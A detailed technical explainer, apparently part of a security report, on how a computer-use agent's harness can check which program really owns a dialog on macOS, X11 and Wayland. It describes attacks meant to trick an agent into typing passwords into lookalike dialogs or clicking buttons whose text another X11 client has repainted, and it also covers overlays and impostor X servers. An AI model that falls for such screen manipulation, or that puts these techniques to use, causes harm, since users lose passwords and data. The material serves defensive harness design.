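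Apple released macOS 27 on September 14, 2026, according to iClarified's *macOS 27 Golden Gate Release Notes* (2026). The forum thread covers only the beta, so it doesn't show how the released version behaves. Apple's notes for the 27.2 and 27.3 betas, reproduced in Releasebot's *macOS Updates & Release Notes* (2026), list no change to the window list, but Apple has little reason to announce a change to something it never documented.

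The uncertainty hardly matters for a working harness, because it already has the screen recording permission and the PID remained available in all of these accounts that mention it. A blank name is missing information and shouldn't count for or against the window.

### From a PID to a program

The easy way to identify a program is by its bundle identifier. Common Agent Runtime looks up a macOS application by its PID and reads its bundle identifier without checking a signature. This is fine for the code's purpose, which is finding Safari's window. It would be a poor defense, because the developer sets the identifier in a settings file, and a malicious app can use the same identifier as an Apple program.

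A code signature seals a program's code and identifier together, so macOS can detect later changes to either. An agent also has to check who signed the program, because anyone can make an ad hoc signature, which uses no certificate and can contain any identifier.

Apple's Security framework can check both at once. SecCodeCopyGuestWithAttributes finds the running code that belongs to a process, and SecCodeCheckValidity tests it against a written requirement. For the program that asks for administrator passwords, a suitable requirement is:

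`identifier "com.apple.SecurityAgent" and anchor apple`

The requirement `anchor apple` accepts only Apple's own software. `anchor apple generic` also accepts software signed with certificates that Apple issues to outside developers, so a harness that uses it alone would trust every registered developer. To recognize a particular company's app, the requirement has to include the team identifier Apple assigned to that company.

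The check should be on the running process. Checking the file at the process's path is weaker, since a malicious program may have started from one file and then replaced it with a trusted one.

SecCodeCopyGuestWithAttributes accepts either a PID or an audit token. The token is safer because macOS recycles PIDs, as Apple's *xpc_connection_get_pid(_:)* warns, and because a process that replaces the program it is running keeps its PID but gets a new token. Apple's published source file *OSX/authd/process.h* shows that the macOS service that decides on administrator requests creates its record of a process from audit information.

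However, the window list doesn't include audit tokens. A reply in *Access to process unique id*, a thread on Apple's forum, explains that there is no obvious function for turning a PID into an audit token because PIDs are reused, and the PID may already belong to another process when the program asks. Programs normally take the token from a connection or other object they already have, but a harness looking at an unexpected dialog has no connection to the process behind it.

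It can still make the conversion fairly safe by reading the window list twice:

1. Record the window's number and its owner's PID.
2. Get the audit token for that PID.
3. Check the signature of the code that the token identifies.
4. Read the list again, and continue only if the same window number still has the same PID.

A window normally disappears when its owning process exits, so a window still present at step 4 should have belonged to the same process throughout. The harness may be unable to get a token for a process that runs under another account, as some system processes do. It then has to use the PID for the signature check, which makes the second reading even more important.

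### The programs behind genuine dialogs

The harness also needs to know which program should be showing each dialog. Apple publishes no list for this purpose, and the programs can change between versions. On recent versions these are the main ones:

- SecurityAgent asks for an administrator's name and password.
- UserNotificationCenter asks whether an app may use the camera, the microphone, the user's contacts and similar resources.
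- coreautha handles requests for a fingerprint through Touch ID.

SecurityAgent's dialog appears on the user's ordinary desktop, where a harness can capture it, unlike the default administrator prompt on Windows. The dialog's presence in a screenshot therefore doesn't prove whether it is genuine or fake.

Apple's programs draw these windows, but an app can add its own explanation to an administrator prompt, and most privacy prompts contain a sentence that the app's developer wrote. *Detecting Screen Recording Permission on Catalina* quotes a developer's complaint that the screen recording prompt had no room for one. In 2025 Apple fixed a flaw, CVE-2025-31250, that let a program put another app's name on a genuine privacy prompt.

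An ordinary program can call the macOS function CFUserNotificationCreate to make UserNotificationCenter display an alert with a heading, message and icon that the program supplies. The alert can contain text fields, including one that hides what the user types. A malicious program can therefore put a password box in a window that belongs to an Apple program with a valid signature. A policy that trusts UserNotificationCenter for everything would approve that password box. A better policy allows permission prompts from UserNotificationCenter but doesn't let the agent type a password into any of its windows.

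macOS can tell a click from a mouse apart from a synthetic click, meaning one that software generates, and a harness produces only synthetic clicks. Since macOS 10.14, the system has ignored them on privacy prompts, even from programs with Accessibility permission. An agent that clicks "Allow" on a genuine prompt should therefore see no result, while the same click works on an imitation. For the most sensitive permissions, including Accessibility, the user has to go to System Settings and turn on a switch.

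Researchers have found ways around this protection, and it doesn't clearly cover administrator password dialogs. Support staff can often fill those in through remote-control software, which also relies on synthetic input. A harness should assume that SecurityAgent's dialog will receive any password the harness types into it.

### Open and save panels

When a user picks a file in a sandboxed app's open panel, macOS gives the app access to that file. If the app drew the panel itself, it could see the names of files it isn't allowed to see, or pretend that the user had chosen one. A separate Apple process therefore runs the panel and passes only the user's choice back to the app. Since macOS 10.15, this process has also run the open and save panels of apps that aren't sandboxed.

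The panel looks like part of the app, but one lookup may attribute it to the app and another to Apple's panel service. As with embedded windows on Windows, the harness should check both processes and accept the panel only if it recognizes the app and the other process is Apple's panel service.

An app gains little by drawing a fake open panel, because clicking a file there doesn't give the app access to anything. The genuine panel is more useful to a dishonest app, because apps can add a message and their own controls to it, such as a menu of file formats or a text field. The panel service's signature authenticates the list of files, but not a password field that the app has added below it.

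### A genuine dialog and a lookalike

Suppose an agent is updating a program when a dialog appears: "Updater wants to make changes. Enter your password to allow this." In one case, the update really does need administrator rights and macOS shows its own dialog. In the other, a malicious app has copied the dialog and named itself SecurityAgent. A harness might get the following results, in which the numbers are only examples:

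| | Genuine dialog | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Window number | 2207 | 2213 |
| Owner PID | 812 | 4873 |
| Owner name | SecurityAgent | SecurityAgent |
| Title | Empty | Empty |
| Layer | Above ordinary windows | The same |
| Bounds | 260 × 300, center of the screen | The same |
| Bundle identifier | com.apple.SecurityAgent | com.apple.SecurityAgent |
| Signed by | Apple | Nobody (ad hoc signature) |
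| Meets the requirement for SecurityAgent | Yes | No |

The fields that describe the window don't distinguish the two. The PIDs differ, but the numbers 812 and 4873 don't show which is genuine. The harness can tell only by using the PID to check the code signature, and it should refuse to type if that check fails.

The lookalike's author could avoid the bad signature by showing the dialog through AppleScript, Apple's scripting language, as much Mac malware does. The window might then belong to osascript, the Apple program that runs such scripts. Its signature satisfies `anchor apple`, so a harness that checks only for Apple's signature would type the password. The full requirement still fails, because osascript has a different identifier.

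The signature check can't detect that an attacker triggered a genuine dialog, because the process that owns the window meets the requirement for SecurityAgent. The window list doesn't show which program made the request or whether the user's task required administrator rights at that moment.

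## X11: why a correct owner does not vouch for the pixels

On X11, the older of the two Linux display systems, a harness can usually get a reliable PID for a window. That PID is weaker evidence than on Windows or macOS, because any program connected to the display can draw inside another program's window. A harness can therefore identify a dialog's owner correctly while the model reads text that an attacker drew there.

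### One set of numbers for every program

The X server controls the screen, keyboard and mouse. Programs that connect to it, called clients, send it requests to do things such as create a window or draw text. The server gives each client a range of IDs for its windows, images and other resources, but by default a client can put any ID in a request, including the ID of another client's window.

Wiggins (1996), in *Analysis of the X Protocol for Security Concerns*, went through the protocol's 120 or so requests and listed the harm that a malicious client could do with each one after connecting. These matter most for dialogs:

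- GetImage copies the pixels of another client's window.
- PutImage, ImageText8 and other drawing requests paint in it.
- ConfigureWindow moves it, resizes it or changes its place in the stack.
- ChangeProperty alters its title and other data attached to it.
- CreateWindow can put a new window inside it, or an invisible window over it that takes the user's input.
- SendEvent sends it fake clicks and keystrokes.

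The invisible window can be hard to notice because the malicious client can forward the stolen input with SendEvent, so the program underneath keeps working. The owner lookup can still find the invisible window, as it can find hidden windows on Windows.

X11 has no equivalent of Windows integrity levels, so the windows of a program running as root are as exposed as any other program's. X programs running under Wayland usually share an X server, so they are still exposed to each other.

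Joanna Rutkowska, the security researcher who founded the Qubes operating system, gave the best-known demonstration on her blog, The Invisible Things (2011). As an ordinary user, she ran `xinput`, a standard diagnostic tool, to print the code of every key pressed. When she switched to root in a second terminal, the tool printed the keystrokes of the root password. She argued that separate user accounts and sandboxes don't help if the programs they separate can reach the same X server.

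An owner check can stop an agent from typing a password into a fake dialog on X11, but it can't keep the password secret, because another client can record the keystrokes that the harness sends to a genuine dialog.

### Two sources for a PID

Many programs write their own PID in _NET_WM_PID, a property (a named piece of data) attached to their windows. The server doesn't check whether the PID is correct. When X developers discussed having the standard client libraries set the property automatically, one of them asked for it to be clear that clients could misrepresent it. Coopersmith (2007), in *Get an X window ID*, replied that they already could, and hoped that window managers, the clients that arrange windows and draw their title bars, "know not to trust it for much".

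ChangeProperty also works on other clients' windows, so an attacker can write a false PID on a genuine dialog. A mismatch in _NET_WM_PID therefore doesn't prove that the dialog's own program set the false value.

The X-Resource extension provides a better answer. Ylimäki, in *The X Resource Extension*, specifies a request called XResQueryClientIds, which works as follows:

1. The harness sends the ID of any window.
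2. The server works out which client's range contains that number.
3. The server returns the PID it has recorded for that client.

The X server takes the PID from the credentials of the client's connection, according to a copy of its source code kept by NetBSD. On Linux the kernel supplies these credentials, so the client can't simply choose a number.

If the server can't identify a client, it omits that client from its reply without reporting an error, so a harness has to treat a missing answer as unknown. Missing answers may be common on some other Unix systems. Huddleston Sequoia (2023) pointed out in *SCM_RIGHTS* that the server prefers the system function getpeereid where it exists, and that function returns the user and group but not the PID.

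Most window managers put each program's window inside a frame of their own, so looking up the outermost window gives the window manager's PID for almost everything on the screen. The harness therefore has to look inside the frame for the program's window, as it does with Microsoft Store apps on Windows.

PID reuse is a bigger problem on X11 than on the other platforms. The server looks up the PID when the client connects, but a process can leave its open connection to a child process and exit. Wiggins also lists SetCloseDownMode, a request that lets a client keep its windows on the server after it disconnects. An X11 window can therefore outlast the process that created it. Reading the owner twice doesn't help if the server returns the PID it recorded earlier, because that PID may now belong to a trusted program. A harness that watches windows as they appear can do better by rejecting any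 window that appeared before its supposed owner started.

The harness can identify the program from the PID by reading the path of its executable from Linux's `/proc` directory. Linux programs usually have no code signature, so the harness has to check that only root can change the file, or compare it with the package manager's records.

### Containers, remote computers and SSH

The two sources of a PID give different results when a program on one computer shows its windows on another, which X11 allows. They also give different results for containers, which isolate programs and can give them their own PID numbering.

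| Where the program runs | _NET_WM_PID, if honest | X-Resource query on Linux |
|---|---|---|
| On the same system | Its PID | PID of the process that opened the connection |
| In a container on the same computer | Its PID inside the container | Its PID in the X server's numbering |
| On another computer, connected directly | Its PID on that computer | No PID |
| On another computer, through SSH | Its PID on that computer | PID of the local SSH process, or none |

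The X-Resource specification doesn't mention containers, so the entry in the table follows from how Linux translates a PID for the process that reads it. A program that sees itself as PID 7 inside a container might be PID 48213 outside, and a harness that looked up 7 on the host would examine an unrelated process. If the harness and the X server run in different containers, the PID that X-Resource returns may also point to the wrong process.

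A program running in a container or separate directory tree may still have access to the display. Tim Starling's *X11 security isolation* (2016) reports that programs confined with schroot, which gives them a separate directory tree, could still reach the host's X server by default. The server was also listening on a Linux "abstract" socket, which isn't a file, so hiding files didn't block it. Starling's remedy was to turn that socket off.

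With SSH, the local `ssh` program opens the connection to the X server on behalf of the remote program. The remote program therefore looks local, as Srb (2017) explains in *Tag forwarded X11 connection as remote*. When Jackson (2015), in *[PATCH] os*, tested this, the server recorded the PID and command name of the `ssh` process. Jackson (2016), in *xserver*, changed the server to treat any client whose executable is named "ssh" as remote. The server checks only the name, so a local program called "ssh" counts as remote and a forwarding tool with another name may still count as local.

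`ssh` is a genuine system program in a protected folder, so it passes any check of its file, even though the program responsible for the dialog is on a computer the harness can't inspect. The policy should therefore treat windows owned by `ssh` as coming from an unknown program.

### A genuine dialog with altered words

Suppose a malicious program starts a disk utility, which asks "Erase the backup drive?" and offers the buttons "Erase" and "Cancel". An attack on the agent could then go like this:

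1. The malicious program uses QueryTree, which lists windows, to find the ID of the dialog.
2. It paints over the question, writes "Install the update?" in its place, and changes the label "Erase" to "Install".
3. The model reads the screenshot and requests a click on "Install".
4. The harness looks up the window at that point. The server correctly names the disk utility, whose file is genuine and which the policy allows to show dialogs.
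5. The click reaches the disk utility, which erases the drive.

A malicious program can draw false words in a disk utility's window. The words last only until the utility repaints that area, but the program can draw them again. The X server keeps no record of which client drew which pixels, and the attack adds no window for the harness to find. At least one experiment on agents has relied on an X11 window list, which can't reveal this kind of tampering.

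Attacks that use a window of their own leave more evidence:

| What the attacker does | Owner at the click point | How a harness could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the dialog with a window that takes clicks | Attacker | The owner lookup |
| Covers it with a window that lets clicks through | Disk utility | A list of every window covering the point |
| Puts a child window inside the dialog | Disk utility or attacker, depending on how far the lookup goes | The owner of every child window |
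| Draws directly in the dialog | Disk utility | Nothing in the window list |

Wiggins describes an early version of the overlay, in which a client creates a window with no background and draws in it. To the user, the drawing appears to belong to the windows below.

The harness could check for direct drawing by comparing the screenshot with the text that the dialog supplies for screen readers. The harness has already verified the program that supplies this text, so a mismatch would suggest that another program had changed the pixels. The check fails for programs that supply no such text, and an attacker running as the same user may be able to interfere with the program itself.

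### Trusted and untrusted clients

Wiggins proposed dividing clients into trusted and untrusted groups and giving the user a way to tell them apart. A separate program, the security manager, would follow the keyboard focus and the pointer, query the server about whether the window receiving input belonged to an untrusted client, and show the answer in a window that no other client could cover. A harness needs a similar check, and it too must track keyboard focus.

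The published extension, SECURITY, kept the two groups but left out the uncoverable window. Under the *Security Extension Specification* (Wiggins, 1996), a client's group depends on the authorization data it uses to connect. If an untrusted client names a trusted client's window in most requests, the server replies that the window doesn't exist, so the untrusted client can't read the window's pixels or draw in it. The server also stops untrusted clients from reading keystrokes meant for trusted ones.

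The protection has gaps that matter for dialogs. Untrusted clients can still open ordinary top-level windows, including lookalike dialogs, and can place an invisible top-level input window over a trusted dialog. They are also not protected from each other.

Few people used the SECURITY extension, partly because of compatibility problems. Rutkowska's post prompted a bug report, *GUI/App level isolation in Xserver/Linux* (marek, 2011), in which the X developer Daniel Stone said the extension was neglected because nobody had bothered with it. In *Xlibre*, a reader comment on the Linux news site LWN, cortana (2025) recalls that many programs broke completely when treated as untrusted, and that for many years Debian changed OpenSSH so that it didn't use the extension by default.

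### Access-control hooks and namespaces

X developers later added the X Access Control Extension (XACE), which lets other extensions inspect and refuse requests at set points in the server. XACE has no policy of its own, and without a usable one it offers ordinary desktop users little protection. X-SELinux supplies a policy based on the labels of SELinux, a Linux system for restricting what programs may do. Stone recommended X-SELinux as well maintained and powerful, but another participant in the bug report could find no practical examples of a secure configuration.

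The most recent attempt to isolate X11 clients is an extension that separates them into namespaces, which Enrico Weigelt proposed to the X.Org developers in March 2025. In the discussion (Weigelt 2025, *RFC*), Coopersmith compared it with Trusted Solaris, which isolated clients by security label and returned false success messages so that fewer programs would break. Weigelt then started XLibre, a fork of the X.Org server, and included the extension in its first release, according to Linuxiac's *XLibre Xserver v25.0 (Beta) Marks Official Debut*.

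*Xnamespace extension v1.0*, the fork's documentation as of March 2026, describes a design in which each namespace has its own clipboard, and clients can't send messages to clients in another namespace or access their resources. This should stop an isolated program from drawing text into a dialog in another namespace. The "root" namespace has no restrictions. An administrator defines the namespaces in a file that the server reads at startup, and nobody can add one while the server is running.

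The server assigns a client to a namespace by its authentication token. Bachmeyer (2025), in *Re*, quotes a complaint that recent distributions no longer require a token and instead admit clients based on which user they run as. On such a system, an administrator would have to turn token authentication back on before using namespaces. A malicious program that can read the user's files may also be able to copy the token for the root namespace, so the extension needs to be paired with a file sandbox.

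The documentation doesn't mention covering windows in another namespace, so a harness shouldn't assume that overlays are impossible. Some Linux distributions had adopted XLibre by 2026, according to Ivonblog, a personal blog, but installing the server doesn't by itself create namespaces.

### Can X11 be restricted without replacing it?

Defenders of X11 argue that its weaknesses come from the server's default policy and that a small change can fix them. In *X11 myth*, the developer dec05eba changes a few lines in the server so that a keylogger receives only the keys typed into its own window, while selected programs such as the window manager keep wider access. No client needs modification.

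That works against the keylogger but doesn't address drawing. In his slides *Securing X*, Packard, a long-time X developer, lists spoofed output and screen capture as separate problems from reading and faking input. He notes that the simple input fixes, which deliver events only to a window's owner and switch off the testing extensions, break accessibility software. They would probably break many harnesses too, because harnesses often use the same extensions to click and type. Stone also listed pop-up menus, the clipboard, brightness keys and virtual keyboards among the things that blanket isolation would break.

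Exempting selected programs avoids much of this damage. But somebody then has to decide which programs qualify and establish their identity, which moves the harness's original problem into the X server. Packard suggested making most clients untrusted and marking the exceptions by authorization data, by a special user or group, or by SELinux label. Another LWN reader, pizza (2026), objects in *Wayland starting to work* that a new XLibre feature is of little use until applications, toolkits, drivers and other X servers support it, while people stay with X11 to avoid breaking things.

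X11's defenders have a better argument about programs that run as the same user. A reader on OSNews points out that such programs can already edit the user's profile and change which libraries other programs load, even under Wayland. Isolating windows therefore gives limited protection against an ordinary program with no sandbox, since that program can put its code inside the disk utility and draw the false question from there.

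The argument doesn't cover sandboxed apps. A sandbox that blocks access to the user's files also blocks those tricks, but an unrestricted X connection lets the app get around the sandbox. Restricting X11 would make the owner check much more useful against a sandboxed app.

A stricter solution gives each group of programs its own X server. Rutkowska's Qubes does this, so programs in one virtual machine can't connect to the main server or record keys typed in another. The drawback for a harness is that the main server can identify only the group a window came from, so the harness has to look inside the group to find the individual program.

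### Impostor servers

All of these checks assume that the harness is talking to the real X server. *The importance of mutual authentication* (Obenour, 2020) showed that clients don't verify this. On a typical system, programs connect to the server through a socket in a shared temporary folder. If the real server exits and removes its socket, another user's program can create a replacement and wait for clients to connect.

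Obenour described the attack as difficult, because many graphical programs exit when the server does and a new server won't start if its socket is taken. The attack is more realistic against a program that starts while a session is closing, or one that a scheduler starts outside any session with the display set to the usual `:0`. Some harnesses run this way, as background services, and an impostor could give them forged screenshots, window lists and PIDs.

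The flaw is CVE-2020-25697. *Fwd* (Coopersmith, 2020) called it an omission from X11's security model that the developers couldn't fix by adding a missing check, and said they hadn't accepted any of the proposed solutions. Debian's *CVE-2020-25697* calls it a design limitation that is unlikely to go away before "the world moves to Wayland". Moving the socket to a private folder would help, but *Re* (Seleznev, 2020) objected that this would stop people running X programs as a different user.

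A harness can protect itself without waiting for a general fix. Obenour suggested that clients read the server's user ID from the connection and accept only trusted IDs, normally root and the client's own user. This stops an impostor running under another account but not a program running as the same user, which could also change the setting that tells the harness which display to use.

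## Wayland: what the compositor knows and what an agent can ask

Wayland blocks most of the ways X11 lets programs access each other, but it also removes the window lookup that a harness needs. The compositor has the PID of every connected program and the position of every window, but the core protocol has no request that returns either for another program's window. Some desktops provide this information through their own interfaces, while others don't make it available to ordinary programs.

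GNOME's compositor is Mutter and KDE Plasma's is KWin. Sway, Labwc and several smaller compositors share a library called wlroots.

### How a program connects and gets a window

A Wayland client connects through a socket, usually in a folder that only the user can open. Another user's program can't put an impostor there, as it can on X11. The client then gets a window in four steps:

1. The client opens the socket, and the Linux kernel records the client's PID, user and group.
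2. The compositor accepts the connection and can read the kernel's record with a library function, wl_client_get_credentials.
3. The client creates a surface, which is an area it can draw in, and asks for it to become a window.
4. The compositor chooses where to put the window. It sends the client a size but no position.

Each connection has its own numbering for surfaces and other objects, so a client can't refer to another program's window. It can't read that window's pixels, draw in it or move it. Unlike an X11 client, a malicious Wayland client can't paint new words into a genuine dialog.

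As on X11, the client can't choose this PID, but ManKier's *wl_client*, a copy of the manual for Wayland's server library, warns that PIDs "are not a reliable way to identify a client". Ser, a Wayland developer, added the warning in *server* because systems reuse PIDs. *Draft*, a proposed change to the library, would let the compositor get the more stable PID file descriptor directly from the socket.

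The record can also identify the wrong program without any attack. A compositor sometimes starts a client itself and gives it an already open connection, which carries the compositor's own credentials.

### What an ordinary client can't find out

A harness that runs as an ordinary client can't complete the first two steps of the check. The compositor has the window under the click point and its owner's PID in memory, but the harness has no standard way to request them.

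Reading every message between the clients and the compositor wouldn't be enough either. One participant in *Wayland Security Modules*, a 2025 discussion of access checks for compositors, pointed out that you can't tell from these messages which part of a screenshot belongs to which program, because "window positions are never communicated". A check that needs this information has to run inside the compositor.

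Everything a harness can use is therefore an addition to the core protocol:

| Source | Who can use it | PID | Screen position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ext-foreign-toplevel-list | The compositor decides | No | No |
| wlroots toplevel management | The compositor decides | No | Monitor only |
| GNOME's GetWindows | Desktop portals | No | No, only the size |
| KDE's window-management protocol | KDE's own components | Yes | Yes |
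| KDE's getWindowInfo | Programs in the user's session | No | Yes |
| KWin script | Programs in the user's session | Yes | Yes |
| Sway's own socket | Programs that can open the socket | Yes | Yes |
| ScreenCast and RemoteDesktop portals | Programs the user approves | No | Position of a shared monitor only |
| Accessibility bus | Programs in the user's session | PID of the process describing the element | Unreliable |

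### Window lists for taskbars

Wayland calls an ordinary application window a toplevel. According to Wayland Explorer's *Foreign toplevel list*, the ext-foreign-toplevel-list protocol sends three strings for each toplevel: a title, an application identifier (app_id) and a window identifier. The compositor generates the window identifier and must never reuse it. A harness can use it to confirm that a window is the same one it saw earlier, but not to find the process behind it.

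The older wlroots protocol, described in Wayland Explorer's *list and control opened apps*, is for taskbars and docks. It also reports each window's monitor, parent window and whether it is active, and it lets a client activate or close the window. With either protocol, a harness could learn that a window titled "Authentication Required" is open, but not who created it or whether a click would land there.

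Sway, Labwc, Hyprland, COSMIC and niri support the ext protocol, while Mutter 51 and KWin 6.7 don't. Using wlroots doesn't guarantee support, since Wayfire uses it and lacks the protocol.

### GNOME's window query

GNOME Shell, the part of GNOME that runs inside the compositor, has a GetWindows method that programs call over D-Bus, the system Linux programs use to exchange messages. In version 49, it returns each window's title, app ID, size, focus state and a few other properties, according to Debian's *org.gnome.Shell.Introspect.xml*. Even if a harness could call GetWindows, the result wouldn't be enough to complete the check.

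A developer who tried to call it got an "access denied" error. GNOME developers explained on GNOME Discourse, the project's forum, that the Shell accepts calls only from the desktop portals unless the user turns on "unsafe mode" in a debugging console. They said a program can't promote itself to a privileged component because that would defeat the purpose. In *introspect*, Müllner (2021) made the list of allowed callers reusable so that other GNOME services could apply it too.

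That leaves extensions, which are JavaScript programs that run inside the compositor. An extension can read any window's PID and position and pass them to a harness over D-Bus. But the user has to install it, and unless its author restricts who may call it, every other program in the session can get the same information. A malicious program running as the user can also install its own extension, and once that loads at the next login, the harness can no longer rely on anything the compositor returns.

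### KDE's queries and scripts

KWin has a protocol that provides nearly everything a harness needs. According to Wayland Explorer's *application windows management*, the protocol sends each window's PID, absolute position, title and app_id, and whether the window is excluded from screen captures. KDE's taskbar needs this information, but the documentation forbids regular clients to use the protocol.

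KWin enforces the ban. Its code as of late 2024 (KDE, 2015) hides this protocol and several others from a client unless they are listed in the client's desktop file, the small settings file that describes an installed application. KWin finds that file from the path of the client's executable or from an ID supplied by a sandbox. An environment variable can turn off the whole check. Wayland Explorer's table marks KWin as lacking its own protocol, probably because an ordinary client can't see it.

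Ordinary programs can call KWin's D-Bus method getWindowInfo, but it doesn't return the PID. In KDE's *dbus interface test* (2018), the test program gives its window the app_id "org.kde.foo", and KWin returns that string in two fields. A third field contains the test program's name, which KWin appears to take from the executable's file name. An attacker can choose the file name as easily as the app_id.

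A caller has to supply the window's internal ID. A related method, queryWindowInfo, has the user click on a window instead. KDE's *Add a method to dbus interface to query information about a window* argues that this is safe because the user stays in control, but that argument is weaker when software can produce the click.

The working method is a KWin script, which runs inside the compositor. jinliu's *kdotool* is a command-line tool that writes a short script, loads it into KWin over D-Bus, runs it and deletes it. *kdotool* can find the topmost window under the pointer and return its PID and position. A harness can therefore move the pointer to the target, look up the window there, verify the process and then click.

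KDE enables this by default, so any unsandboxed program can use a script to get information that the protocol doesn't expose. A sandboxed app normally can't, because Flatpak, a common system for installing sandboxed Linux apps, limits which D-Bus services its apps can reach.

### Sway's socket

Sway has a socket for scripts and status bars, and one request to it returns a tree of all windows with their PIDs and rectangles. A harness must work out from this tree which window is on top at the click point. Hyprland and niri have comparable interfaces with different formats, so a harness needs separate code for each.

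### Desktop portals

A desktop portal is a service that lets a program request something, such as a screen recording, which the user approves in a dialog. GNOME Shell 41 closed its screenshot interface to ordinary programs, according to a GNOME bug report, and a portal replaces it.

The ScreenCast portal returns a video stream of whatever the user chose to share, with its size and, for a monitor, its position. The portal's picker lists the open windows, as Uluisik (2022) describes in *introspect*, but the program gets only the user's choice.

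One advantage of sharing a single window is that the stream contains only that window's pixels, so another program's overlay doesn't appear in it. But the overlay can still be on the real screen, where it may receive the agent's click, and a system dialog in another window will be missing from the stream.

The RemoteDesktop portal lets a program send mouse and keyboard input once the user agrees. It reports which kinds of input the user allowed, but gives no information about the window that receives the input. *Exploring the Fragmentation of Wayland, an xdotool adventure*, by the maintainer of the X11 automation tool xdotool, reports that GNOME 48 repeatedly showed an "Allow remote interaction" prompt, with no apparent way to make the permission permanent.

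An agent that depends on this portal for input can't approve the first request, because it can't click or type until somebody else approves it. A harness can avoid the portal by creating a virtual keyboard and mouse through the kernel, which normally requires root access. The compositor treats their input as coming from real hardware, so the agent could then approve portal requests itself.

### The accessibility bus

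Linux programs describe their buttons and text fields to screen readers over a separate D-Bus connection called the accessibility bus. The bus gets the PID of the process behind each description from the kernel and can supply it on request. A harness can therefore find the focused text field and the process that described it without going through the compositor.

It is difficult to match the description to the screen because a malicious program can describe a dialog it never displays, or omit one that it does. Window position doesn't help, because a Wayland client doesn't know where its window is and can't report screen coordinates correctly. Weghorn's *Add a window manager that retrieves screen coords from KWin* gets the window coordinates for GNOME's accessibility inspector by loading a script into KWin. Since KWin didn't return the script's output over D-Bus, the tool had to read it from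 the system log.

The accessibility bus is more useful as a second source. If the compositor reports that one process owns the focused window and the bus reports a focused password field in a different process, the harness should stop.

### app_id

The app_id, which appears in almost every list above, is a self-declared name. A client sets it with a request to identify the "general class of applications" a window belongs to (*Function XdgToplevel.setAppId*). It is meant to let a desktop group windows and find the right icon.

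Legitimate programs do not always send an accurate or constant app_id. Blender's *Incorrect call to set_app_id on Wayland* describes Blender, a 3D program, sending its window title as the app_id. A client may also change its app_id while running. In *xdg shell*, Glogowski had the specification mention this because LibreOffice, for example, presents itself as several applications, depending on the open document.

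Desktops use the app_id to choose which application name and icon to show. GNOME Shell matches it to an installed application's desktop file, according to a comment in niri's *gnome shell introspect* code. A malicious program using the app_id of GNOME's Settings could therefore appear in the dock under the genuine name and icon.

*Application identifiers*, a proposal to the Wayland developers, would have the compositor generate an identifier that other programs can't guess. The compositor could then recognize a returning program and restore its permissions, but would need another way to establish which program it was.

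### How a sandbox vouches for an app

The security-context-v1 protocol provides stronger evidence for sandboxed apps, because the sandbox supplies the name before the app starts. Wayland Explorer's *Security context* describes the mechanism. With Flatpak it works roughly like this:

1. Flatpak creates a new socket and passes it to the compositor.
2. It attaches three labels to the socket: the sandbox engine ("org.flatpak"), the app's ID, and an ID for this running copy.
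3. It starts the app inside the sandbox, with access to the new socket but not the ordinary one.
4. The compositor attaches the labels to every connection that arrives on the new socket, and can hide sensitive protocols from those clients.

The app can't change these labels. Ser designed *security-context-v1* so that Flatpak doesn't have to keep running. When the app exits, the system closes a file the app was holding open, and the compositor stops accepting connections on the app's socket.

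Sway passes the labels on. After the change in GitHub's *Expose sandbox properties via IPC JSON, criteria, title format* (2025), its socket returns them alongside the ordinary app_id. Suppose a game from Flatpak opens a window and sets its app_id to `org.gnome.Settings`. Sway would report:

| Field | Value | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| app_id | org.gnome.Settings | The game |
| sandbox_engine | org.flatpak | Flatpak |
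| sandbox_app_id | org.example.Game | Flatpak |

A harness should use only the last two fields. An empty sandbox field means only that the window has no sandbox label, which is normal for unsandboxed programs. *Add support for Wayland security-context-v1*, Ser's request for Snap (Ubuntu's sandboxed package format) to support the protocol, was still marked "New" in 2024.

The labels are reliable against a sandboxed app but not against an ordinary program running as the user. The protocol doesn't verify that the program creating the socket is Flatpak, so a malicious program could claim to be Flatpak and attach a trusted app's ID. A compositor could check the claim against the record Flatpak keeps for each running app, but according to Rust Digger's *security-context-v1 engines*, that record is in the user's runtime folder, where the same program could write a false one. Compositors should,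 however, prevent sandboxed apps from creating their own contexts, as KWin does.

### Xwayland, proxies and namespaces

X programs run on Wayland through Xwayland, an X server that is a Wayland client. They all share Xwayland's single connection to the compositor, so the credentials on that connection identify Xwayland or the compositor that started it. To identify the individual program, the compositor or harness has to query Xwayland through the X-Resource extension. A KDE library does this for X windows, although according to its documentation it "does nothing when running outside of X11".

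Xwayland can also show a whole X desktop inside one window, which has the app_id `org.freedesktop.Xwayland` whatever programs are inside (Fourdan, *xwayland*). A Flatpak app with access to X11 connects to Xwayland directly, so its X windows don't carry the security labels.

A proxy hides the PID of the program behind it. Waypipe, which displays remote Wayland programs on a local screen, makes its own connection to the compositor, so the compositor gets Waypipe's PID, just as an X server gets the PID of `ssh` when X11 is forwarded. Flatpak apps reach D-Bus through a helper program, so the accessibility bus may return the helper's PID.

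Containers can make file paths unreliable, as well as PIDs. *Allow blacklisting some wayland interfaces* (apol, 2019) proposed KWin's check of executable paths. Other KDE developers pointed out that a program in a container can have the same path as a trusted program on the host while being a different file. The version KDE adopted tried to compare the two files, but in some containers it compared the program with itself. Containers can also block access to the process information the check needs. A harness that identifies programs by path has to confirm that the path refers to the host's own files.

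### Prompts above the clients

A compositor can draw a prompt itself above every window, so no client can cover it or draw in it. GNOME Shell does this for administrator passwords and dims the rest of the screen. The prompt isn't a client's window, so it has no separate owner to look up. A harness on GNOME would need an extension that can tell the Shell's own dialogs from client windows to recognize the prompt.

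On KDE, a separate program shows the administrator prompt, and on Sway, the user chooses which program shows it. These programs are ordinary Wayland clients with PIDs, so a harness can check them.

A client can still imitate all of these, and can fake GNOME's dimmed screen much as malware fakes the Windows secure desktop. It can't capture the real desktop without permission, so the user's dimmed windows would be missing from the fake. A careful person might notice this, but a model that sees only one screenshot has little to compare it with.

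On KDE and Sway, an attacker can also use layer-shell, a protocol for panels and notifications that can place a surface above ordinary windows. KWin's list of restricted protocols doesn't include it. A malicious client can use it to create the same click-through overlay as on Windows. The client has to know where the dialog is, which an unsandboxed program can find out from a KWin script or Sway's socket. Sway's window tree doesn't include layer-shell surfaces, so a harness that relies on the tree will miss the overlay. Mutter doesn't support layer-shell.

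### The dispute over automation

The maintainer of xdotool writes that Wayland "eliminates everything xdotool can do". The maintainer objects more to the lack of a common replacement than to the security goal. A single tool can work under almost any X11 window manager, but on Wayland it needs a separate implementation for each compositor. The maintainer would accept any protocol that provided the same functions.

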